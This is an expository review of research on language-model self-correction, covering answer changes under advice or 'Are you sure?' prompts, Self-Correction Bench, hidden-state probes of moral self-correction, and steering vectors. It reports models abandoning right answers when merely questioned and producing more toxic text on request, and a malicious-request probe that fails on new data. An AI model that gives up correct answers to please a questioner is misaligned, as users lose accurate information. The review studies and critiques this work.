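Advice from a source of known accuracy is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change a model's confidence. Suppose Gemma picks b with a confidence of 0.80, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser has done what it does 70% of the time. The new confidence in b should be

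0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

Under Bayes' rule, confidence in b should fall by 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.63, so b is still the better choice. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, a fall that large would take its confidence in b to 0.37, and Gemma would switch to a. If the adviser had picked b, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. Gemma's response to agreement was much closer to ideal, with rises averaging 1.1 times the prescribed size.

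An average of ratios is unreliable because a ratio becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. An ideal reasoner with two options switches when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With the first answer again hidden, Gemma's thresholds were far higher than that.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma mostly switched below |
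|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should not affect a model's answer. Gemma still changed its answer more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77.

When Gemma could see its first answer, the two biases had opposite effects. It still overreacted to disagreement, by a factor of about 2, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than this overreaction lowered it, leaving it slightly overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models too deferential. But a deferential model should also give too much weight to agreement, and they found little sign of that.

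### Asking the model to revise only if it is unsure

If a model can partly tell which of its answers are unreliable, a prompt could ask it to use that ability. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-3.5 ten times on each of 100 GSM8K problems, and it answered 87 of them consistently. They then told it that its answer contained problems and asked it to find and fix them. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the consistent questions and rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the other 13. Sampling new answers would on average have left both figures unchanged, so the criticism seems to have helped where the model was unsure, although a rise of 11.5 points on 13 questions is only about one and a half more correct answers.

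They then tried a conditional prompt: "If you are very confident about your answer, maintain it. Otherwise, update your answer." On the full GSM8K test, GPT-3.5 got 80.1% of its initial answers right. This was a newer version of the model than the one in Huang and colleagues' first experiments. The keep and fix rates below are calculated from the shares of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

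| Self-correction prompt | Keep rate | Fix rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems and improve | 91.4% | 20.6% | 77.3% |
| Revise only if unsure | 96.6% | 17.6% | 80.9% |

The conditional prompt prevented about three fifths of the losses seen with the critical prompt, but it also lost about one seventh of the fixes. That is a better tradeoff than Yang and colleagues found when they told Llama3-8B that its answer was probably right, which halved the fix rate. Most of the benefit, however, comes from avoiding the critical prompt's damage. Compared with the first answers, the conditional prompt produced about 46 fixes and 36 losses among 1,319 problems. This net gain of about 10 is not statistically significant, since McNemar's statistic is about 1.2, far below the required 3.84.

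Li and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. The conditional prompt alone raised accuracy in 16 of the 20 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. The improvement they report in all 20 cases required an extra step, in which the model chose again whenever its first two answers differed. Since that step gives the model a third attempt at the questions that are hardest for it, a fair comparison would be a majority vote over three fresh answers.

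They also claim that the model can assess its own confidence, because its self-assessment agreed with the ten-run consistency check on 95 of the 100 questions. The self-assessment prompt was the same kind of instruction to keep or update the answer. A model that ignored the condition in the prompt and solved each problem again would also keep its answer on the questions it answered consistently and often change it on the others. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model uses any estimate of its confidence.

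As expected, adding "find your problems" to the conditional prompt lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 75.9% for an older version of GPT-3.5. Adding "please" raised it to 77.9%. Differences of about a point could be chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, object that asking a model whether it is confident gives only a qualitative answer. They measured how often models change their answers and what happens in the layers when they do. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied calibration under persuasion.)

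### Answers that waver

Gemma never changed a visible answer when the researchers only allowed it to. Zhang and colleagues used a more pointed prompt, "Are you sure? Think and answer again," on 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, and models often changed their answers. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other three, because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always makes it right.

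| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 60% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% |

Llama was almost as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. The difference was larger for the stronger models, but all of them lost accuracy.

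Over a ten-round conversation, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A model that tossed a coin in every round would do so on only about 17%, so guessing doesn't explain how often GPT-3.5 switched back and forth. It also seems to have switched more as the conversation went on. Judging by the table, it changed about 39% of its answers after one prompt, but changing more than six times on 81.3% of questions means that it changed an average of at least 57% of its answers per round. One possible reason is that each change gives the model another example of changing its answer, and it continues the pattern.

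The researchers used the tuned lens to estimate which answer the Llama models would choose if they stopped at a given layer. The lens translates the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In one example, the estimate moved steadily towards the right answer through the layers during the first response. When the model was asked "Are you sure?", the estimate wavered and ended on the wrong answer. Across the questions, the internal answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% after "Are you sure?", compared with 8.3% for first answers.

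Zhang and colleagues also compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." In Llama-3-8B, the two prompts produced very similar curves across the layers, and the researchers conclude that asking a model to check has much the same effect as telling it that it is wrong. A neutral request would be a useful control here too, because any second request might produce a similar curve.

They then estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the final answer by removing it and recalculating the probability of that answer. When a model had overturned a right answer, the self-correction prompt was the largest contributor more often than the question or the first answer was. This is partly expected, because the question alone had led the model to the right answer. When a model kept a right answer, its first answer was never the largest contributor. This may still be compatible with the Gemma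 results, because a model can often work out the same answer again from the question. Removing the first answer may therefore change little, even if its presence makes the model more confident.

Changing the layout of the prompt is a better test of cause. When the researchers repeated the question after "Think and answer again", GPT-4o changed 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and lost 0.5 points of accuracy instead of 4.9. The repetition added no new information, so about half of the changes to right answers depended on the layout of the request. Llama-3.1-8B improved much less proportionally, changing 52.8% of its right answers instead of 58.8%.

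Training on a few examples had a larger effect. The researchers took conversations in which the model had changed a right answer to a wrong one, four for Llama and ten for the GPT models, and edited the second answer so that it stayed right. After this training, none of the three models changed any right answers. A model that never changed any answer would also achieve this, and Llama's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points after revision. GPT-4o gained 4.1 points, which means it corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. It is surprising that ten examples were enough to make GPT-4o change only wrong answers, and the result needs replication.

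On longer tasks, the causes are harder to isolate. In a simulated household, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of tasks at first and 14.2% when it tried again after reviewing its attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe the failures as human-like biases, including overthinking and cognitive overload. In their examples, a model kept planning without acting, or failed to use the required command format after a long prompt. Failed attempts contained more thinking steps and longer prompts, but attempts that go badly tend to take longer, so the extra length may be a result of the failure.

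All these experiments predate 15 February 2025. When Zhang and colleagues later tried a few examples by hand on an updated GPT-4o, it kept its answers more often, including answers it had previously changed.

### Errors in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently depending on where it appears. For example, the question might be "What is 1 + 1?", followed by the wrong answer, "The answer is 3." In one version, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. In the other, it is part of the user's message, and the model writes a new response. Tsui used trivial questions, GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and solutions to harder math problems (PRM800K) in which language models had made real errors.

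The blind spot is the share of accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with error in own turn / accuracy with error in user's turn)

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. The next table gives their average accuracy.

| | Trivial questions | GSM8K | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
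| Error in model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The models had the knowledge to answer most of these questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model, had a smaller blind spot, at 41.4%.

These results resemble the bias that Kumaran and colleagues found, but the design changes both whose error it is and where the error appears. When the error is in the user's turn, the model starts a new response and can solve the problem from the beginning. When it is in the model's turn, the answer already looks complete, and the natural continuation is to stop. Tsui recognises that the design can't separate authorship from position, and makes no claim about authorship. Nobody asks the model to check the error in its own turn, so this version also tests backtracking. Neither version covers a self-correction prompt, which would put the error in the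 model's turn and then have the model write a new response.

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. "Wait" adds no information about the problem, but the text that follows it is likely to be a reconsideration. Every solution in the benchmark is wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

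Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections of example responses used to train ordinary assistants, the median response contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Length accounts for some of the difference, because reasoning models write much longer responses and the list of words also includes common words such as "but" and "no".

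A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples of responses from reasoning models, over 98% of them from non-mathematical sources. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn. The fall also makes the blind spot smaller, but it was much smaller than the rise. Models that developers had trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

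Tsui also shifted the model's hidden states directly, from those it has when the error is in its own turn towards those it has when the error is in the user's turn. The direction of the shift came from the average difference between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K errors in the model's own turn from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state along this direction, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

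The benchmark's errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as part of the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, and might have gotten some of those right on a fresh attempt without seeing the error. Moving a model's own mistakes into the user's message therefore removes only a small part of the problem.

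### Evidence and framing

A reason to change an answer is evidence if it makes the answer less likely to be right. Examples include a failed check, disagreement from an adviser who is better than chance, and a model's tendency to give different answers to the same question. Repeating the question at the end of the prompt changes only the framing. So does telling Gemma that an answer came from a similar model instead of from itself, at least if the two are equally reliable.

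"Are you sure?" is harder to classify, because people probably ask it more often when they have noticed a mistake. Suppose users ask it after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A model that was 90% confident should then lower its confidence to

0.90 × 0.20 / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

A model that is 90% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question should keep that answer when asked again, unless users ask again more than nine times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. At 70% confidence, which is about Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BoolQ, the ratio would only have to exceed 2.3. Some of Llama's switching could therefore be reasonable, because being asked again can be a sign that the first answer was wrong.

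In the experiments, the researchers asked the follow-up question after every answer, so it carried no information about whether the answer was right, but the models had no way to detect this. Telling them would be a good test. If a model treats the question as a sign of a mistake, it should change fewer answers once it is told that the question follows every answer. If it changes just as many, the wording alone is probably enough to make it switch.

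*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) recommends setting the temperature to 0, which limits random changes, and using "fair" prompts that don't bias the model towards changing its answer. Fairness is hard to judge from a prompt's wording, since the neutral-sounding "Are you sure?" had almost the same effect inside Llama-3-8B as "You are wrong."

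## What can be read from hidden states during self-correction?

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, with no labels showing which ones relate to toxicity or stereotypes. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a hidden state. Most probing studies of moral self-correction come from one research group, with Guangliang Liu as first author. The group reports that self-correction prompts activate a moral concept inside the model but only slightly reduce the immorality measured in its hidden states.

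### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To build one for toxicity, a researcher runs labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through the language model and saves a hidden state h for each text at a chosen layer. The language model's weights stay fixed. The probe has its own weights w, one for each number in the hidden state, and a constant b:

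p(toxic) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two toxic texts have the states (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two non-toxic texts have (0, 2) and (1, 3). A linear probe with weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = 0 gives both toxic texts a score of 2 and both non-toxic texts a score of −2. The sigmoid function converts these scores to toxicity probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the model's first answer has the state (3, 2) and its revised answer has (2, 3), the scores are 1 and −1, and the toxicity probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

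The researcher can train a separate probe for each layer to see where in the model the property becomes readable, or apply one probe to every round to see how the property changes. Liu's group mostly uses the direction w by itself and measures the cosine similarity between w and the hidden state:

cos = (w · h) / (|w| × |h|)

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, it falls from 0.20 to −0.20. But the cosine also depends on parts of the hidden state unrelated to toxicity. If revision moved the state from (3, 2) to (6, 5), the probe's score would still be 1, but the cosine would fall from 0.20 to 0.09 because the state became longer.

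### What a successful probe shows

If a probe makes accurate predictions on new texts, the hidden states contain information about the property, or about something that usually goes with it. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict those labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising each word's label.

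| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the second could have memorised most of what it learned. This is a good reason to use linear probes.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that these control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Toxicity is usually a property of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that could be adapted. Its probes predicted whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) would succeed. Patching worked more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could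 do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

A probe trained to detect toxicity from hidden states during self-correction might only detect the length of the dialogue, because later rounds have longer dialogues and usually less toxic text. Shuffling the toxicity labels among answers from the same round would test for this.

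Probes can fail on new kinds of text. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests was 99.6% accurate on data like its training set, but 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two other collections of malicious requests. The probe had probably learned word patterns specific to its training data.

Even a probe that works everywhere doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes of the hidden states could read how deeply the brackets were nested, a distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

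Larger models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often recover category relations from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but changing the states along the directions it found had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Probes can also find information that the model does use. In an experiment Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe to adjust hidden states, and the model then got better at matching verbs to their subjects. An intervention of this kind is needed to tell whether the model uses what a probe finds.

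### The latent-concept account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory behind the group's experiments. It tries to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues propose that every training document has an underlying concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and that a model must infer this concept to continue the document well. Its prediction is then an average over possible concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. They proved that the right concept comes to dominate this average as examples accumulate, provided that a simple statistical process generates the training text, the model fits it perfectly,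 and the concepts differ enough from one another. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset.

Liu and colleagues applied this idea to moral self-correction in their 2025 study of convergence. They assume just two concepts, a moral one (C₊) and an immoral one (C₋):

p(y | x) = p(y | C₊, x) × p(C₊ | x) + p(y | C₋, x) × p(C₋ | x)

Here x is the whole dialogue so far and y is a possible output. Suppose y is an insult that the model would write with probability 0.01 under the moral concept and 0.40 under the immoral one. If the moral concept has a weight of 0.3, the probability of the insult is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.283. If a self-correction prompt raises the weight to 0.9, the probability falls to 0.049, even though the insult's probability under each concept stays the same.

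The equation can't be wrong, because it holds for any way of dividing the possibilities into two. The account is testable only if we take it to mean that the hidden states carry the weight p(C₊ | x) and that prompts work mainly by changing this weight. Prompts could also work by changing p(y | C₊, x), which depends on the prompt too. The term "concept" is also loosely defined. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts as a concept any hidden information that helps the model learn from its prompt.

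Liu and colleagues argue that activating the moral concept lowers the model's uncertainty, but the equation doesn't imply this. If each concept always led to one particular answer, raising the moral weight from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. The entropy would fall again only if the weight rose further, say to 0.9.

In the 2024 version of the study, Liu and colleagues tried to derive how the weight changes from round to round. Their formula multiplies the moral concept's weight by two numbers below 1 in each round, one for the instruction and one for the previous answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, each round leaves the weight at 56% of its previous value. They conclude that it ends up near zero but still above the immoral concept's weight, which is impossible because the two weights must add up to 1.

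The derivation leaves out the same calculation for the immoral concept, which is multiplied by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the two concepts are equally likely before any text, the odds in favour of the moral concept grow by a factor of 0.56/0.06, or about 9.3, in each round. Its weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.70 after one round and 0.96 after two. The corrected derivation still predicts that the weight levels off, but near 1 instead of 0. The 2025 version of the paper omits the derivation.

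### Toxicity over ten rounds

Liu and colleagues measured the concept by training a toxicity probe on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then computed the similarity between the probe's direction and the hidden states of Zephyr-7B during detoxification, averaged over all layers. The probe was 91% accurate, which is hard to judge without knowing how many of the comments were toxic. If one in ten were, a probe that always output "non-toxic" would be 90% accurate. The paper also defines the direction inconsistently, as the probe's weights for non-toxic text in the main text and for toxic text in the appendix.

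For bias, they instead rewrote each question as a statement that expressed the stereotype, and used the hidden states of these statements as the reference direction. They used no classifier, so the direction may also reflect the statements' topic or wording.

The usual prompts asked for a less toxic completion each round, and the hidden states' similarity to toxicity settled after several rounds. When the researchers gave harmful instructions in every round, the hidden states became more toxic than with no instruction. In a third condition, they used the usual prompts except at rounds 2, 5 and 8, where they asked for a completion "much more toxic than the last sentence". The hidden states immediately became much more toxic, even when all the earlier instructions had been moral.

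Liu and colleagues call this property of the concept "irreversibility". They seem to mean that the concept stays moral as long as the instructions do, but the word fits poorly because a single instruction can reverse the concept.

The sudden reversal is also hard to explain on the Bayesian account. In the corrected example, four moral rounds would raise the odds in favour of the moral concept from 1:4 to about 1,900:1. One equally strong instruction in the other direction would divide those odds by four, leaving them at about 470:1. A model that reverses at once is probably following the latest instruction instead of adding up the evidence from the whole dialogue. A defender could reply that Xie and colleagues assume a single concept per prompt, so their theory doesn't cover a dialogue with conflicting instructions.

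Because the researchers chose when to insert the harmful instructions, this experiment is good evidence that instructions change the hidden states. It doesn't show that this change makes the new text toxic. The input also contains the instruction and the earlier answers, so the probe may partly detect that someone has asked for toxic text. But the moral prompts mention toxicity too, so the word alone can't explain the difference.

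### Predicting changes in uncertainty

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the concept is linked to uncertainty, which they had measured with semantic entropy and found to fall over the rounds. They took 2,000 text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts and picked two rounds at random from each dialogue. For every layer, they calculated how much the similarity to the probe direction had changed between the two rounds. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on 1,600 dialogues to predict from these changes whether uncertainty had risen. On the other 400 dialogues, its accuracy averaged 83.18% over five runs.

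This is a correlation, though they present it as support for a strong causal relationship. Both quantities change over the rounds, so each could depend on the round without affecting the other. Suppose similarity to toxicity and uncertainty each fall by about the same amount every round. The classifier could then use the similarity to identify the later of the two rounds and predict lower uncertainty for it. It would be right almost every time, even if changing the concept had no effect on uncertainty.

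The generated text could also cause both changes. If the model starts repeating one bland sentence, its hidden states become less toxic and its outputs less varied.

How impressive 83.18% is depends on the class balance, meaning how often uncertainty fell or stayed the same. The study doesn't report this.

| Share of pairs where uncertainty did not rise | Accuracy of always predicting "did not rise" | Classifier's advantage |
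|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33 points |
| 70% | 70% | 13 points |
| 80% | 80% | 3 points |

If 80% of the 400 test cases belonged to one class, always guessing that class would have got 320 right, compared with about 333 for the classifier. Such an imbalance is plausible if the researchers always put the earlier round first, because uncertainty generally fell over time. If the order was random, the classes would be closer to even, but the classifier could still have relied on which round each hidden state came from. Comparing the same two rounds in every dialogue, such as rounds 1 and 4, and reporting AUROC would address both problems. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to change the concept directly in the hidden states, keep the text the same, and measure uncertainty again.

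### The superficial hypothesis

A year before the final version of the convergence study, the same group drew a less favorable conclusion from similar measurements. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, on detoxification, BBQ's questions about stereotypes, and Winogender, a test of gender bias in pronouns. Self-correction improved the results on all three. The hidden states were much the same with or without the self-correction instructions in the early layers, and began to differ at around layer 15 on BBQ and Winogender and layer 23 on detoxification.

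Even then, the differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the best value for detoxification was about 0.98 and the worst about 1.03. If the scale is one minus the cosine, as its range suggests, both states were almost at right angles to the probe direction and differed by about three degrees. Liu and colleagues concluded that self-correction is superficial, because the model reaches a more moral output through a shortcut, without removing the immorality in its hidden states.

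The study doesn't report how much ordinary toxic and non-toxic comments differ on this scale, so it is hard to tell whether a change of 0.05 is small. Self-correction would have covered a twentieth of the distance if they differed by 1.0, but most of it if they differed by 0.06.

For each bias question, researchers in the same study compared two instructions, the first of which had led to a wrong answer. They used the difference in hidden states to predict whether the second would lead to the right answer, with 88% to 98% accuracy depending on the type of bias. The study again doesn't report the class balance, but if the result holds up, the hidden states contain a good deal of information about which instructions work.

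In another test, Liu and colleagues included the correct answer in the instruction. Accuracy rose to 100%, compared with 63% for the least specific instruction, yet the hidden states still showed considerable similarity to bias. They take this as a sign that the model can make moral decisions without becoming more moral inside. A simpler explanation is that the question still describes a stereotype, so the model has to represent it, just as a person who recognises and rejects a stereotype has it in mind.

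The researchers also looked separately at the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. On the question tasks, the attention outputs became less similar to bias over the rounds, while the feed-forward outputs became more similar, and by the second round were more similar than they had been without instructions. The researchers suggest that self-correction changes the associations between words but does not change stored immoral knowledge. The two parts are less separate than this implies, because the prompt can change a feed-forward layer's output only through attention.

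The most convincing evidence for superficiality comes from reading the model's revisions rather than from a probe. The researchers read its revisions of 300 text fragments and found that in 87% of them it tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. In one example, a footballer is suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The second version repeats the sentence and adds that she has apologised, and the third adds a remark about the effect on her sport. The insult stays in every version, but a toxicity score for the whole passage could still fall because the insult makes up a smaller part of it.

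### Recognising the better answer

If a model removes toxicity because it recognises it, it should also be able to tell which of its answers is less toxic. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested this with Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights. They also compared self-correction with aided correction, in which a second model from DeepSeek commented on each answer. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

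| | No instruction | Self-correction | Outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased answers, age | 58.6% | 87.0% | 98.8% |
| Unbiased answers, disability | 69.4% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Toxicity score | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

The researchers then showed Mistral-7B two of its own completions from the same dialogue and asked which was less toxic. The model chose more accurately when it had the self-correction dialogue as context. But its accuracy was lower than the share of dialogues in which self-correction had reduced toxicity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't necessarily recognise which completion is less toxic.

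These two percentages aren't directly comparable. The share of successful dialogues is based on comparing the first completion with the last, whereas the model chose between two random completions, which might be almost equally toxic. A model could make its text less toxic in 90% of dialogues and still struggle with such close pairs. A fairer test would be to have the model choose between the first and last completions.

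On BBQ, the model had to identify which social group the question stereotyped. For four of six types of bias, it did worse when its input included the self-correction dialogue, even though that dialogue helped it avoid biased answers. This is better evidence that the model can produce the right answer without understanding the problem well, although the longer input may also have distracted it.

The study also measured how similar the model's hidden states were to those of texts it calls warrants. For BBQ, a warrant is a sentence that states the correct answer or explains why the other answers are biased. For detoxification, it is an example of a toxic fragment with a much less toxic completion. On detoxification, removing the outside feedback from the input did not change this similarity, which the researchers call strong evidence that the model relies on superficial word associations.

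Outside feedback lowered the toxicity score to 0.022, about half the score for self-correction alone. If the feedback changed the model's text this much without changing the similarity, the measure probably missed whatever the feedback did, so a probe that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing relevant changed.

The title's claim about innateness goes further than the experiments. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't acquire moral self-correction during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Testing that would require comparing models at different stages of training. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that the texts developers use to train models in self-correction contain shortcuts that help a model correct itself but make it harder to teach the model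 to diagnose what was wrong.

### Whether the findings conflict

The findings of an activated moral concept and barely changed hidden states seem contradictory partly because the studies made different comparisons. The convergence study found a clear gap between moral and harmful instructions, while the superficiality study found a small gap between moral instructions and no instructions. Two opposite instructions could easily push the hidden states further apart than one instruction would alone.

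A small change in hidden states can also have a large effect on the output. A token's logit equals the cosine between the final hidden state and the token's output vector, multiplied by the lengths of both. If the product of the lengths is 100, raising the cosine by 0.05 raises the logit by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150 if the other logits stay the same.

The latent-concept account doesn't require the model to remove anything, either. In the insult example, the prompt gives the immoral concept less weight, but the concept still exists and would still produce the insult 40% of the time. This fits the finding that one harmful instruction brings the toxicity straight back. Liu and colleagues regard the convergence results as support for the superficial hypothesis. They suggest that similar dialogues appeared in the model's training data and that the model continues them in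 the usual way.

A model that keeps "a bunch of cowards" through three versions of its answer has probably not noticed what is wrong with it. It may only have moved towards the kind of text that usually follows a request to be less toxic, such as a mention of an apology. Such a case would be a problem for the account if activating the moral concept required the model to notice what is wrong.

In the superficiality study, the right answer to BBQ's age questions had an average rank of 2.46 among the three options when self-correction succeeded and 2.79 when it failed. Reweighting would produce this pattern, because a modest shift is more likely to put the right answer first when it is not far behind. An average of 2.46 means that the right answer was often second or last even in the successful cases, although the paper describes it as "already top-ranked" in them.

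It is unclear how the account would apply to arithmetic, where the right answer changes with each problem and no single concept like "non-toxic" covers all the right answers. A general concept such as "careful working" might help, but a toxicity probe can't detect it. Liu and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of their analysis and note that hidden states in other domains would need different probes.

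## Does a self-correction prompt push hidden states in a particular direction?

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and colleagues measured how much and in what direction a model's hidden states change from one of its answers to the next. A probe instead compares hidden states with a direction learned from labelled texts. When the prompt asks for less toxic text, the hidden states move away from toxicity. Adding the same change to the hidden states also makes the model's first answer less toxic, without any revision.

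The second result comes from an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than most probe results. But it doesn't show whether a self-correction prompt works by causing this movement.

### Shifts, steering vectors and activation addition

Write h̄ₖ for the average hidden state over the tokens of the answer in round k, at one layer. The prompt-induced shift is the difference between this average and the one for the previous answer:

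Δₖ = h̄ₖ − h̄ₖ₋₁

Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers. The first answer has two tokens, with the states (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), which average (2, 2, 2). The revised answer's tokens have the states (0, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3), which average (1, 3, 3). The shift is then (−1, 1, 1).

To find out whether this shift has anything to do with toxicity, we need a direction to compare it with. A steering vector is the difference between the average states of two groups of texts:

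v = mean(toxic) − mean(non-toxic)

If toxic texts average (3, 1, 2) and non-toxic texts average (1, 1, 3), the steering vector is (2, 0, −1). The cosine similarity between the shift and the steering vector is

cos = (Δ · v) / (|Δ| × |v|) = (−2 + 0 − 1) / (√3 × √5) = −0.77

The negative sign means the revision moved the states away from toxicity. In a real model the vectors have thousands of numbers, and two random directions are almost at right angles. With 4,096 numbers, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size, so even a cosine of −0.2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

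Activation addition turns the measurement into an intervention. While the model is generating text, the researcher adds a vector to its hidden state at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α × Δ

With h = (2, 1, 1) and α = 2, the new state is (0, 3, 3). If this is the last layer and an insulting word has the output vector (1, 0, −1), the word's logit falls from 1 to −3. Its probability relative to any word whose logit stays the same falls by a factor of about 55. When the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the change first, so the effect is much harder to predict.

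### What Lee and colleagues found

The study asked its six small open models to make text less toxic, more toxic, more moral or less moral. Each of these four tasks had a strong and a weak version of the self-correction prompt. For comparison, the researchers used a neutral prompt that asked the model to be more concise, and random directions in place of the steering vector. They also built steering vectors from separate collections of text, to check that the results didn't depend on one dataset.

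On detoxification, Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score fell from 0.573 to 0.191 in the first round. Three more rounds brought it down only to 0.154, so the first round accounts for 91% of the improvement. The shifts aligned with the steering vectors, and the sign was the expected one: towards toxicity when the prompt asked for toxic text, and away from it when the prompt asked for clean text. (The paper also states that weak prompts for making text less moral lose their effect, which its own table of results contradicts.)

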